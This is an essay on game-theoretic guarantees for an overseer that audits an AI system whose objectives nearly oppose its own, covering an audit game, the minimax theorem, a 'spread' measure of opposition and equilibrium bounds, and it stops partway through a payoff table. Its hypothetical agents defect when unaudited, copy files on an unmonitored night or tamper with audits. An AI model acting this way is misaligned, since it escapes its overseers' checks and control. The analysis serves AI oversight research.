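# Worst-case guarantees for an overseer facing an AI system whose objectives are nearly opposed to its own

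## What an overseer can be sure of when facing a hostile agent

People who use an AI system usually check some of its work by reading a sample of its output, going through its logs, or approving its riskier steps by hand. Checking everything would take too much time and money, so a system whose objectives differ from its overseer's may misbehave in the part that goes unchecked. How well the overseer can still expect to do is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result also depends on what the others do. Game theory has an exact answer for the case where every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. That answer rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928).

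An AI system's objectives are unlikely to be exactly opposed to its overseer's. Even a system with thoroughly bad objectives would probably share a few preferences with the people who run it, such as keeping the data centre from flooding. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, treats AI agents as strategic players and includes the question of how different forms of misaligned incentives affect outcomes. Half of the mathematics of zero-sum games, in which the players are exactly opposed, applies unchanged to partly opposed agents, but the other half depends on exact opposition.

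### Payoffs, strategies and guarantees

The simplest case has two players, an overseer and an agent. The overseer (economists say "principal") is the party whose outcome is at stake, and the agent is the AI system or person working under oversight. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and higher is better. The overseer's payoff is u and the agent's is w. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

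A strategy is a complete plan of action. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) illustrates the idea with chess, where a strategy for White is a set of instructions covering every position in which White has to move. Once both sides have fixed their plans, those plans determine every move. The definition is useful because it reduces a long and complicated interaction to a single choice on each side. For example, one strategy available to an agent is to behave well for a month, then copy the files on the first night without monitoring. Strategies can also be random. An overseer may decide to audit with probability 0.8 and use a random number generator to decide each case.

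A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Under commitment, the overseer instead announces a binding strategy first, and the agent then responds in its own interest.

The two players are fully opposed when the agent's payoff w is a negative multiple of the overseer's payoff u, plus a constant, so that w = c − ku with k positive. The values of k and c don't affect the agent's behaviour, because they never change which of two options it ranks higher. This situation is usually called a zero-sum game.

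The guaranteed payoff, v, is the highest expected payoff that the overseer can secure whatever the agent does. To find it, take each strategy x open to the overseer, work out the expected payoff under the agent's most damaging reply y, and pick the x for which this worst figure is highest:

v = max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ]

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) calls this number by its established names, "maximin value" and "security level", and describes maximin as a way for a player to protect itself against an adversary.

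### The audit game

A small example makes the definition concrete. The overseer either audits a piece of the agent's work or trusts it. The agent either complies with its instructions or defects. The overseer's payoffs are illustrative and come from no real deployment:

| | Agent complies | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer audits** | 4 | 6 |
| **Overseer trusts** | 8 | 0 |

Trusting an agent that complies is the best outcome for the overseer, because the work gets done without spending resources on an audit. Auditing good work halves that value. Auditing a defection is worth 6, because the overseer learns how the agent misbehaves and can act on it. An undetected defection is worth nothing. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a richer model of the same kind with many steps, in which the AI either acts or asks, the human either trusts or oversees, and each has a separate reward.

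Suppose first that the overseer must pick one action and stick to it. Always auditing yields at least 4, while always trusting may yield 0, so the best guarantee without randomness is 4. Against a fully hostile agent, this choice is unstable. If the agent expects an audit, it complies, because that leaves the overseer with 4 instead of 6. If the overseer expects compliance, it prefers to trust and get 8. But then the agent defects, the overseer prefers to audit again, and the cycle repeats.

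Randomness breaks the circle. Let the overseer audit with probability p. If the agent complies, the expected payoff is 4p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 4p. If the agent defects, it is 6p. More auditing lowers the first figure and raises the second:

| Probability of an audit | Payoff if agent complies | Payoff if agent defects | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
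| 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The worst case is highest when the two figures, 8 − 4p and 6p, are equal, which happens at p = 0.8. The overseer then expects 4.8 whichever action the agent takes, and still expects 4.8 if the agent randomises between them, so v = 4.8.

Randomising raises the guarantee from 4 to 4.8. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) gives general definitions of both quantities, the amount a player can secure without any randomness and the value of the game when randomness is freely available. The difference can be large. In Forgó's example of a penalty kick, which uses invented but plausible scoring rates, a kicker who always shoots to the same side can be sure of only 5 goals in 10 attempts against a keeper who knows it. Mixing left, right and middle in the right proportions secures about 7.2.

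The guarantee of 4.8 is an average, and a defecting agent still escapes detection one time in five. If one undetected defection could be ruinous, its payoff in the table must reflect that. If that payoff is changed from 0 to −1,000, the overseer audits about 99.8 per cent of the time, and the guarantee falls to just above 4.

The guarantee also requires that the agent not learn the result of the draw before it acts, though it may know the audit probability. If the agent could see each draw, it could comply when audited and defect when trusted, and an overseer who audits with probability 0.8 would average 3.2. Auditing everything would then be the better policy, and the guarantee would fall back to 4.

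### The minimax theorem

A hostile agent can do a similar calculation to limit the overseer's expected payoff. If the agent complies with probability 0.6, the overseer expects 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 4.8 from auditing and 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 from trusting, so no strategy can earn it more than 4.8 on average. This is also the most the overseer can guarantee itself, so the agent cannot hold it to less.

The minimax theorem of von Neumann establishes that the two numbers always agree. For any two players with finitely many actions each, if both may randomise,

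max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ]

On the left, the overseer chooses first and the agent replies knowing the overseer's probabilities. On the right, the order is reversed. The left side cannot be larger than the right, because whoever goes second can always do what it would have done anyway. Surprisingly, going second brings no advantage, so the two sides are equal. Without randomness they can differ, and in the audit game they do, with 4 on the left and 6 on the right.

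Forgó recounts that the French mathematician Émile Borel saw the importance of random strategies around 1920, tried and failed to prove the equality, and came to doubt it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) quotes von Neumann's 1953 remark that "there could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem".

The original proof was difficult, but a later one is shorter. In *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Roughgarden (2018) writes the overseer's task as a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The overseer chooses probabilities for its own actions and a number v, making v as large as possible without exceeding the expected payoff against any single action of the agent. Random replies need no extra constraints, because an average of several payoffs is never lower than the lowest of them. In the audit game, the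 two constraints are v ≤ 8 − 4p and v ≤ 6p. The agent's task is also a linear program, the dual of the overseer's, and by a standard theorem the two have the same optimal value. Because computers solve linear programs efficiently, finding v is practical even when the table of actions is large.

### Why caution, equilibrium and commitment give the same number

An overseer facing a fully hostile agent could prepare for the worst case, try to predict an equilibrium, or publish an audit policy and let the agent respond. In a fully opposed game, all three approaches give the overseer the same payoff, v.

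For worst-case play, this is true by definition. It also holds for commitment, because a fully hostile agent's best response to an announced strategy is whatever hurts the overseer most, so the overseer does best to announce the strategy with the highest worst case. In Roughgarden's example of rock-paper-scissors, a player who must reveal a definite move first will lose, but revealing only that each move has probability one third gives the opponent no advantage. Similarly, publishing the audit rate of 0.8 does not make the overseer worse off.

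When the agent is fully hostile, the overseer gets exactly v in equilibrium. If it were getting less, it could switch to its cautious strategy and secure v. If it were getting more, the agent would gain by switching to the mixture that holds the overseer down to v. Roughgarden proves more generally that in a zero-sum game the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies in which each player plays its own worst-case optimum, and that every equilibrium yields the same payoffs. In the audit game's equilibrium, the overseer audits with probability 0.8 and the agent complies with probability 0.6.

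### A guarantee against any agent

The calculation of v did not use the agent's payoffs. The table lists only the overseer's, and the search for the worst reply covers everything the agent could do, whatever its reasons. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that in any game, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to use maximin, but must also know enough about its opponent's to reason about equilibrium. Even when the players are not enemies, each one's guaranteed payoff is the value of an imagined zero-sum game in which the opponent's payoffs are exactly the reverse of its own.

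So the 4.8 holds whether the agent's objectives are hostile, friendly or incoherent, and even if the agent acts by mistake. This is the number's main attraction for AI oversight, since an overseer may have no reliable way to find out a system's objectives.

The guarantee depends on the table being correct. If the overseer left out one of the agent's options, such as tampering with the audit, the minimum was taken over too few options and 4.8 may be too high. Errors in the payoffs can also make this figure wrong. To use a worst-case guarantee, the overseer doesn't need to know the agent's goals, but it does need to know what the agent can do and how much each outcome matters.

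*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) records an older complaint from critics that the minimax solution is too defensive, because it identifies only the best a player can do in the worst possible case. This complaint has little force against a perfect enemy, which will try to bring about the worst case, but it deserves an answer when the overseer faces any other agent.

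When the agent's objectives are no longer exactly opposed to the overseer's, the overseer can still secure v, and it still receives at least v in every Nash equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove this for all finite two-player games, using the same switch to the cautious strategy. However, the argument that capped the overseer's payoff no longer holds. In the audit game, the agent can still hold the overseer to 4.8 by complying with probability 0.6, but it may have no reason to.

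When the players are not fully opposed, cautious play and equilibrium play can give different payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with three actions per player in which caution guarantees 5.5, the only equilibrium pays 5.75, and two cautious players who meet each receive 6.125. The equilibrium strategy is also riskier, because the opponent has a reply that cuts its payoff to 2.5. But partial conflict does not always bring a higher payoff. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also discuss an example of partial conflict from the economist John Harsanyi in which the only equilibrium pays each player exactly the guaranteed amount.

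In the audit game, auditing with probability 0.8 gives the overseer a payoff of 4.8 whether the agent complies or defects, so the overseer gains nothing there if the agent turns out to be friendly. To get more than 4.8, it has to audit with a different probability and risk getting less. With probability 0.7, for example, the payoff is 5.2 if the agent complies and 4.2 if it defects. Whether that risk is sensible depends on the agent's own payoffs and how far they depart from full opposition, which a single number called the spread, D, can measure. The overseer can still guarantee itself 4.8, but it may be able to expect more.

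## How to measure whether two sets of objectives are nearly opposed

In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs, u and w, add up to zero at every outcome. *Games of fixed rank* classifies two-player games by the table of these sums. How close the sums are to zero is a misleading measure of how opposed the players are, however, because payoffs have no natural unit and no natural zero.

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) relies on a theorem that a player's preferences between gambles fix its payoffs only up to a positive scale and a constant, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A fully hostile agent may therefore have the payoff 100 − 2u, where u is the overseer's payoff. In the audit game, the two players' payoffs then add up to between 92 and 100, which doesn't suggest full opposition. The opposite error is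 just as easy to make, because dividing both players' payoffs by 1,000 brings every sum close to zero even if the players agree about everything.

### When two players are exactly opposed

One way to avoid the problem of units is to start from the players' preferences. A game is strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their strategies, either neither expected payoff changes or one rises and the other falls. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that these games are zero-sum games in suitable units, and textbooks make the same claim without proof. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) gives two proofs that every finite strictly competitive game satisfies the formula for full opposition, w = c − ku. The converse is immediate, so the formula describes exactly the finite games of complete conflict.

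One proof uses little more than averages. Rescale u and −w so that each runs from 0 to 1. The two tables must have their 1s in the same cells, and also their 0s, since otherwise some change of strategies would help one player without hurting the other. Now suppose the tables differ, and take the cell where they differ most. The players can reproduce this cell's value in the first table by mixing strategies between a cell where both tables have a 1 and a cell where both have a 0. Under strict competition, the mixture must also match the cell's value in the second table, so the average difference across the mixture equals the largest difference anywhere. But the mixture gives some weight to a cell where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller than the largest difference. This contradiction shows that the tables are identical.

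The proof requires the players to be opposed over random strategies as well as definite outcomes. For example, an agent whose payoffs are 10 for a trusted defection, 9 for audited compliance, 8 for an audited defection and 0 for trusted compliance ranks the outcomes in exactly the reverse order to the overseer. But both prefer an audited defection to a trusted agent that flips a coin to decide whether to comply. The overseer gets 6 from the audited defection and an average of 4 from the coin flip, while the agent gets 8 and 5. The rankings alone don't reveal this shared preference. Khan and colleagues warn that players who are opposed over definite outcomes are not always opposed over random ones. They also extend the theorem to games with infinitely many actions, provided that players can mix strategies and the payoff from a mixture is the corresponding average.

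The theorem divides games into those that are fully opposed and those that are not, and a tiny change to one payoff can move a game from one group to the other. An overseer needs a measure of distance to say how close a game is to full opposition.

### The spread

Take a positive number λ that converts the agent's units into the overseer's, and work out u + λw at every outcome. If the players are fully opposed, the right λ makes this quantity the same everywhere. If they are not, it varies, and the smallest possible amount of variation is the spread:

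D = min over λ > 0 of [ max (u + λw) − min (u + λw) ]

The inner maximum and minimum run over all outcomes of the game.

To apply this to the audit game, we need to specify the agent's payoffs. We take the overseer's payoffs, reverse their sign, and add 0.5 if the agent complies or subtract 0.5 if it defects. This agent is almost entirely hostile but slightly prefers to follow instructions.

| Outcome | Overseer (u) | Agent (w) | u + w |
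|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, comply | 4 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Audit, defect | 6 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| Trust, comply | 8 | −7.5 | 0.5 |
| Trust, defect | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With λ = 1, the sum varies between −0.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1. Other scales give larger differences, such as 1.7 for λ = 0.9 and 1.3 for λ = 1.1. So D = 1, one eighth of the overseer's payoff range of 0 to 8.

Doubling the agent's payoffs halves the best λ but leaves D unchanged, and adding a constant to them changes neither. D is in the overseer's units, so it is meaningful only relative to the range of u. It is zero exactly when the players are fully opposed. It cannot exceed the range of u, because the agent's payoffs drop out as λ approaches zero, leaving only u. When no positive λ improves on this limit, D equals the full range. This happens both when the agent shares all the overseer's objectives and when it is indifferent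 to everything. A large D therefore shows that the agent is not nearly opposed to the overseer, but it doesn't show that the agent shares the overseer's objectives.

The spread can also be read as a distance between payoff tables. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) defines one game as an α-perturbation of another if no payoff differs between them by more than α. In the overseer's units, a game with spread D is a D/2-perturbation of some fully opposed game, and D/2 is 0.5 in the audit game. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) describes a wider class of games that share their equilibria with a zero-sum game, and the audit game belongs to this class too.

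### Why correlation can mislead

A more familiar measure is the correlation between u and w, which runs from −1 for full opposition to 1 for full agreement. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) defines the alignment of two parties' objectives this way. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses correlation to define EPIC, a distance between reward functions, which are the numerical objectives that developers use to train AI systems. Correlation does not change when either player's payoffs are rescaled or shifted, so it avoids the defect of the raw sum.

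The weakness of correlation is that it averages over outcomes, while an agent chooses among them. Suppose a game has 100 equally weighted outcomes, written as pairs with the overseer's payoff first. The pair (1, −1) occurs 49 times, (−1, 1) occurs 49 times, and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur once each. Both players' payoffs average zero and have variance 1, so the correlation is the average product, (−98 + 2)/100 = −0.96. An overseer might reasonably treat this agent as an enemy and forecast a payoff of −1 if the agent has to choose between the last two outcomes. The agent would pick (1, 1), the overseer's best result, so the forecast would be wrong by 2, the whole range of the overseer's payoffs.

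The spread detects the problem. For any positive λ, u + λw runs from −1 − λ to 1 + λ, so the difference is 2 + 2λ, and its lower limit is 2. D is therefore as large as it can be. Putting the examples side by side shows how little correlation reveals about the spread:

| Game | Correlation | D | D as a share of the overseer's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit game, fully hostile agent | −1.00 | 0 | 0% |
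| Audit game, nearly opposed agent | −0.99 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Audit game, agent with payoffs 10, 9, 8 and 0 | −0.80 | 4.4 | 55% |
| Hundred outcomes | −0.96 | 2 | 100% |

Correlation also depends on how much weight each outcome receives. If only the last two outcomes of the hundred counted, the correlation would be 1 instead of −0.96. For this reason, *The Axiom of Consent* includes the chosen distribution in its definition and notes that changing the set of situations can change the result. In a game, the agent's choices help determine which situations arise. An overseer who estimates a correlation from past behaviour may therefore be using weights that the agent can later change by acting differently.

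A correlation close enough to −1 does limit the spread, but the more outcomes there are, the closer it must be. With 100 equally weighted outcomes and overseer payoffs split evenly between 1 and −1, the correlation must be about −0.9999 to guarantee that D is at most a tenth of the range. A similar problem arises in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which studies people who act through agents with objectives of their own. Its proof converts a general distance between payoff functions into the largest difference at any single outcome by multiplying by a constant.

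### Splitting a game into a common and an opposed part

Another approach splits the game into a common part, in which both players receive the same payoff, and an opposed part, which is zero-sum. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) applies this split to every two-player game. If the overseer's payoff is u and the agent's is w, each player receives (u + w)/2 in the common part. In the opposed part, the overseer receives (u − w)/2 and the agent receives (w − u)/2. The two parts add up to the original payoffs, and no other split of this kind does.

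A player's "cooperative-competitive value", or coco value, is the highest payoff available to them in the common part of this split plus their minimax value in the opposed part. Kalai and Kalai (2011), *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, gives an example with two hot-dog vendors, here called Ann and Bob. Each can go to an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. Ann earns $3 per customer and Bob earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both choose the beach, where Ann earns $300 and Bob $100. Their highest total is $680, with Ann at the beach and Bob at the airport. The common part is worth half of that total, $340, to each of them. The opposed part is worth $100 to Ann and −$100 to Bob, so their coco values are $440 and $240. They can get these amounts if Ann takes the beach and pays Bob $160 of the $600 she earns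 there.

In the audit game, the common part is 0.25 when the agent complies and −0.25 when it defects, so it looks suitably small. The opposed part is worth 4.75 to the overseer, whose coco value is therefore 5.0, a little above the guarantee of 4.8. But multiplying the agent's payoffs by ten, which doesn't change its preferences, raises the overseer's coco value to 23.4, almost three times the overseer's best payoff in the table. This happens because the formula treats the agent's payoffs as money the agent could hand over, so multiplying them by ten lets it pay the overseer ten times as much.

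Kalai and Kalai avoid this difficulty by restricting the theory to players who can pay each other in a currency that both value one for one. Within those limits, the coco value is well supported. It is the only value that satisfies their six conditions, one of which is that removing one of a player's options never raises that player's value. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) also derives a value that equals it in two-player games. But the coco value describes what the players could obtain through a binding agreement with side payments, so an overseer who has no such agreement with an AI system cannot count on receiving it.

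The split still helps explain the spread. If the agent's payoffs are multiplied by λ, the common part becomes (u + λw)/2. The spread uses the λ that makes this common part vary least, which removes the dependence on units. At that λ, the common part varies by D/2.

### Scores for alignment

Researchers in AI safety have also looked for a number that places any game on a scale from complete conflict to complete agreement. Alex Turner posed this as an open question on an online forum in 2021, and Jacob Stavrianos proposed two criteria for an answer. The measure should take its extreme values for constant-sum games, where the payoffs always add up to the same total, and for games where both players receive the same payoff. It should also stay consistent when the units of the payoffs change, ideally even when only one player's units change. Stavrianos distinguished global measures, which depend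 only on the game, from local ones, which also depend on the players' strategies.

His own candidate is global. It takes the highest total payoff at any single outcome and subtracts the total that the players would receive if each could have its own favourite outcome:

max (u + w) − [ max u + max w ]

The result is zero if some outcome is best for both players and negative otherwise. Stavrianos did not present this measure as a final answer, and its values depend on the units used for payoffs. With the payoffs he chose, Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players can gain from cooperation, each score −2. He attributed this coincidence to the arbitrary size of the payoffs. The game with 100 outcomes scores zero, which indicates full alignment, because one outcome, (1, 1), is best for both players, and the other 99 don't affect the score.

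Vanessa Kosoy answered Turner's question with a local measure, and Turner accepted it as the solution. If the overseer uses strategy x and the agent uses y, the agent's score is

[ u(x, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′) ] / [ max over y′ of u(x, y′) − min over y′ of u(x, y′) ]

An agent scores 0 if it does the worst it can for the overseer and 1 if it does the best it can. Rescaling either player's payoffs leaves the score unchanged. The formula doesn't include the agent's payoffs, but they can affect the score through an assumption about the agent's behaviour, such as that it sees the overseer's strategy and then plays a best response.

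With that assumption, the nearly opposed agent in the audit game can receive very different scores:

| Probability of an audit | Overseer's payoff if agent complies / defects | Agent's payoff if it complies / defects | Agent's choice | Kosoy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.6 / 3.6 | −5.1 / −4.1 | Defects | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 / 4.5 | −4.5 / −5.0 | Complies | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4.8 / 4.8 | −4.3 / −5.3 | Complies | Undefined |

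The agent's objectives are the same in every row. At an audit rate of 0.75, it gets the maximum score because its slight preference for compliance outweighs the 0.5 of harm it could do by defecting. At 0.6, the possible harm is 2, and the agent defects. At 0.8, it cannot affect the overseer's expected payoff, so the formula divides zero by zero. Kosoy's score measures how helpful an action is in a particular situation, so an overseer who saw only the middle row and concluded that the agent was friendly would be badly mistaken about what it would do at a lower audit rate.

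### What a worst-case bound requires

An overseer needs a distance between reward functions that puts an upper limit on worst-case regret, a property that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls "soundness". If an AI system switches to a policy that is at least as good under one reward function, a sound distance limits how much worse the new policy can be under the other. *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC, the distance based on correlation, limits one form of regret but does not give this guarantee.

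Those papers ask whether two objectives nearly agree. Near opposition is the same problem with one sign reversed, since the agent is nearly opposed to the overseer when w nearly agrees with −u. The spread is sound in this sense, by a short derivation from its definition. Suppose that the agent likes outcome a at least as much as outcome b, so that w(a) ≥ w(b). By the definition of D, u(a) + λw(a) exceeds u(b) + λw(b) by at most D. The agent's part of that difference is zero or positive, which leaves

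u(a) − u(b) ≤ D

No change that the agent would willingly make can benefit the overseer by more than D. The same limit holds for average payoffs, so the result also covers random strategies. The agent had to defect at an audit rate of 0.6 because complying would have given the overseer 2 more than defecting, and an agent with D = 1 never prefers an option that is more than 1 better for the overseer.

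No number smaller than the spread, D, would work if the comparison includes all gambles over outcomes. This follows from linear programming duality, which also proves the minimax theorem. In the audit game, compare audited compliance with a defection that the overseer audits half the time. The agent gets −3.5 from either, so it is indifferent between them, but the overseer gets 4 from the compliance and 3 from the defection, a difference of exactly D. Of the measures compared here, only the spread can therefore support a bound on how far a self-interested agent's behaviour departs from the worst case.

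Unlike the guarantee of 4.8, the spread requires some knowledge of the agent. The overseer needs at least an upper limit on D to say how much more than 4.8 to expect. Interviews with an AI system or records of its past behaviour may not provide that limit, because a single outcome that has never come up can make D large.

The spread also includes outcomes that the agent would never choose. Suppose the agent gains a third action, wrecking the data centre, which is worth −100 to the overseer and −1,000 to the agent whether or not there is an audit. The agent's behaviour stays the same, but D rises from 1 to 108, the full range of the overseer's new payoffs, and the overseer's guarantee falls from 4.8 to −100. Leaving this action out would restore both old figures, but they would then hold only if the agent acts in its own interest.

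## The case for treating the agent as fully hostile

An overseer could treat every AI system as an enemy. It would calculate v from its own payoffs and play the strategy that secures v, without considering the agent's objectives. In the audit game, it would audit 80 per cent of the time and expect a payoff of 4.8. The overseer might have done better against an agent with slightly better objectives, but not by much when the two sides are nearly opposed. An agent that acts in its own interest never leaves the overseer with more than v + D, and near opposition means that D is small.

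Caution also has practical advantages. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that nobody knows a fast general method for finding equilibria, even with two players, while v can be computed with a linear program. A game can also have several equilibria, and the players must then settle on the same one, whereas a cautious overseer doesn't need to guess which one the agent has in mind. In one example from Hargreaves Heap and Seven, each player can guarantee itself 2, and the two equilibria give the players 4 and 2 or 3 and 5. If each player picks one of its two equilibrium strategies at random, they fail to match half the time and both get 0, so each averages 1.75, less than the guarantee.

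### How much a self-interested agent can give away

Suppose the overseer has chosen a strategy x, which may be random. Let y\* be the agent's best response to x, and let y° be the reply that leaves the overseer worst off. The central result is that the overseer's payoff against y\* is at most D higher than its payoff against y°:

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x, y°) + D

This follows from the earlier derivation because the agent would willingly switch from y° to its best response, and no change it willingly makes can benefit the overseer by more than D.

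The same derivation gives a tighter limit when the agent gains from the switch. Let λ be the scale that gives the spread. Since u + λw can differ by at most D between the two replies,

u(x, y\*) − u(x, y°) ≤ D − λ[w(x, y\*) − w(x, y°)]

At an audit rate of 0.75, for example, λ is 1 and the agent gains 0.5 by complying. The overseer can then benefit by at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it benefits by exactly that amount, receiving 5.0 instead of 4.5.

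### Bounds on equilibrium and commitment

By definition, no strategy guarantees the overseer more than v, so if the agent best-responds, the overseer gets at most v + D, whatever strategy it chose. This limit applies when the overseer announces a binding strategy in advance. The overseer can always announce its cautious strategy, which guarantees v, so the best commitment is worth between v and v + D. In the audit game, that is between 4.8 and 5.8.

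The same interval contains the overseer's payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The upper limit holds because the agent best-responds in equilibrium, and the lower limit holds because the overseer could always switch to its cautious strategy. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) notes that different equilibria can give a player different payoffs in a game that is not zero-sum. In a nearly opposed game, the overseer's equilibrium payoffs differ by at most D.

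The agent may not behave as predicted when the overseer plays its equilibrium strategy. The overseer's equilibrium payoff is at least v, and the worst reply to that strategy lowers it by at most D. The strategy therefore guarantees the overseer at least v − D, even against a fully hostile agent.

The players might also coordinate their actions. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974 according to the HET Website, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player which action to take. Neither player can gain by doing something else. A coarse correlated equilibrium is less demanding because each player must decide whether to follow its instruction before hearing it, and neither can gain by playing a strategy of its own instead. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium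 is a coarse one.

The interval from v to v + D holds for all of them, by much the same argument. The overseer could opt out and play cautiously, so following the mediator must give it at least v. The agent could opt out and choose the reply that is worst for the overseer, given how often the mediator tells the overseer to take each action, which would leave the overseer with at most v. The agent does at least as well by following the mediator, so the overseer can get at most v + D.

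Real AI systems may not find their best response. The 2017 survey defines an ε-Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. If the agent falls short of its best response by at most ε, measured in the overseer's units, the upper limit becomes v + D + ε. A large mistake can make this limit useless. For example, an agent that complies out of habit when trusted gives the overseer 8, well above 5.8, but it gives up 7 each time, because defecting when trusted would give it −0.5 instead of −7.5. An overseer can benefit a great deal from such mistakes, but it would be unwise to rely on them.

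No upper limit smaller than v + D works for every game. Suppose the overseer has one action and the agent has two, worth 0 and 1 to the overseer and both worth 0 to the agent. For every λ, u + λw takes the values 0 and 1, so D = 1. The guarantee v is 0, but the agent is willing to choose the action worth 1 to the overseer, which is v + D. These two players are not nearly opposed, because D equals the overseer's whole range. Adding a third action for the agent, worth 8 to the overseer and −8 to the agent, makes them nearly opposed, because D is still 1 but is now only an eighth of the range. The agent is still willing to give the overseer v + D.

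In other games, the bound is looser than it needs to be. Suppose the agent in the audit game receives an extra 3 whenever the overseer trusts it, whether it complies or defects. This raises D from 1 to about 3.3. But the agent's choice doesn't affect whether it gets the bonus, so it behaves as before, and the overseer still cannot get more than 5.8, either in equilibrium or by commitment. An overseer should therefore remove any part of the agent's payoff that depends only on the overseer's action before calculating D.

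### The audit game in equilibrium

In the audit game, the equilibrium payoff is at the bottom of the interval. As with a fully hostile agent, whichever pair of actions the players choose, one of them would gain by switching. Both players must therefore randomise, and each is willing to do so only if its two actions give it the same expected payoff.

If the overseer audits with probability p, the agent expects −7.5 + 4p from complying and −0.5 − 6p from defecting. These are equal at p = 0.7. The agent complies with probability 0.6, just as a hostile agent would, and the overseer gets 4.8 from either action, which equals v.

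The agent's slight preference for following instructions lowers the equilibrium audit rate from 0.8 to 0.7, but it doesn't make the agent comply more often. In equilibrium, the agent complies at the rate that leaves the overseer indifferent between auditing and trusting. That rate depends only on the overseer's payoffs, which haven't changed. A mediator wouldn't help either, because the game's only coarse correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium.

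The audit game is not unusual in this respect. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) discusses games with an equilibrium in which the players play every action with positive probability. Pruzhansky had shown earlier that, under fairly general conditions, maximin strategies in such games guarantee the same expected payoff as the equilibrium.

The equilibrium strategy is riskier for the overseer than the cautious one, and its expected payoff in equilibrium is no higher. If the overseer audits at the equilibrium rate of 0.7 and the agent defects, the overseer gets only 4.2. An overseer that can commit to an audit rate in advance can do better than with either strategy, but one that must choose at the same time as the agent has little reason to prefer 0.7.

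### An old dispute about caution

Game theorists have long disagreed about how to play when equilibrium pays no more than caution. John Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable". Hargreaves Heap and Seven work through an example that he discussed in 1964, in which each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

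In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses x with probability 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 1.5. If the column player then switches to y, the row player's expected payoff drops to 0.4. The row player can instead guarantee an expected payoff of 1.5, whatever the column player does, by choosing x with probability 0.25. Similarly, the column player can guarantee its equilibrium payoff of 1.6.

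Harsanyi argued that rational players would use their maximin strategies in these games. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, reports that Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, were unsure what to recommend, though maximin seemed preferable to them. Aumann was firmer in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985), where he found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

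The opposing argument is that two cautious strategies are not stable together. If the column player in Harsanyi's game plays cautiously, choosing x with probability 0.4, the row player can get 1.6 instead of 1.5 by always choosing y. A column player who expected this would change its strategy too, and the equilibrium is the only point where neither player wants to change. Similarly, if the overseer in the audit game audits with probability 0.8, the agent prefers to comply, and an overseer certain of compliance would rather trust it and get 8. But trusting the agent means giving up the guarantee, and the overseer gets nothing if the agent doesn't comply. Experiments haven't settled the matter, since people sometimes choose maximin strategies and sometimes equilibrium ones.

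The audit game is unprofitable by Harsanyi's definition. The agent's equilibrium payoff is −4.7, which it can secure by complying with probability 0.6. But the players' objectives in an unprofitable game need not be nearly opposed. In Harsanyi's example, D is about 2.3 for the row player, whose payoffs have a range of only 3. A large spread allows an equilibrium with a payoff above v but doesn't guarantee one.

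Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, accepted that players in a non-zero-sum game may find strategies that do better than maximin, but argued that players need restraint and co-operation to benefit from them. An overseer has little reason to expect either from an agent whose objectives are nearly opposed to its own.

### When two cautious players do better than equilibrium

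Caution can pay more than equilibrium if both players adopt it. Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, an online post, sets out the payoffs of the three-action game in which two cautious players get 6.125 each, against 5.75 in equilibrium:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y | Column plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
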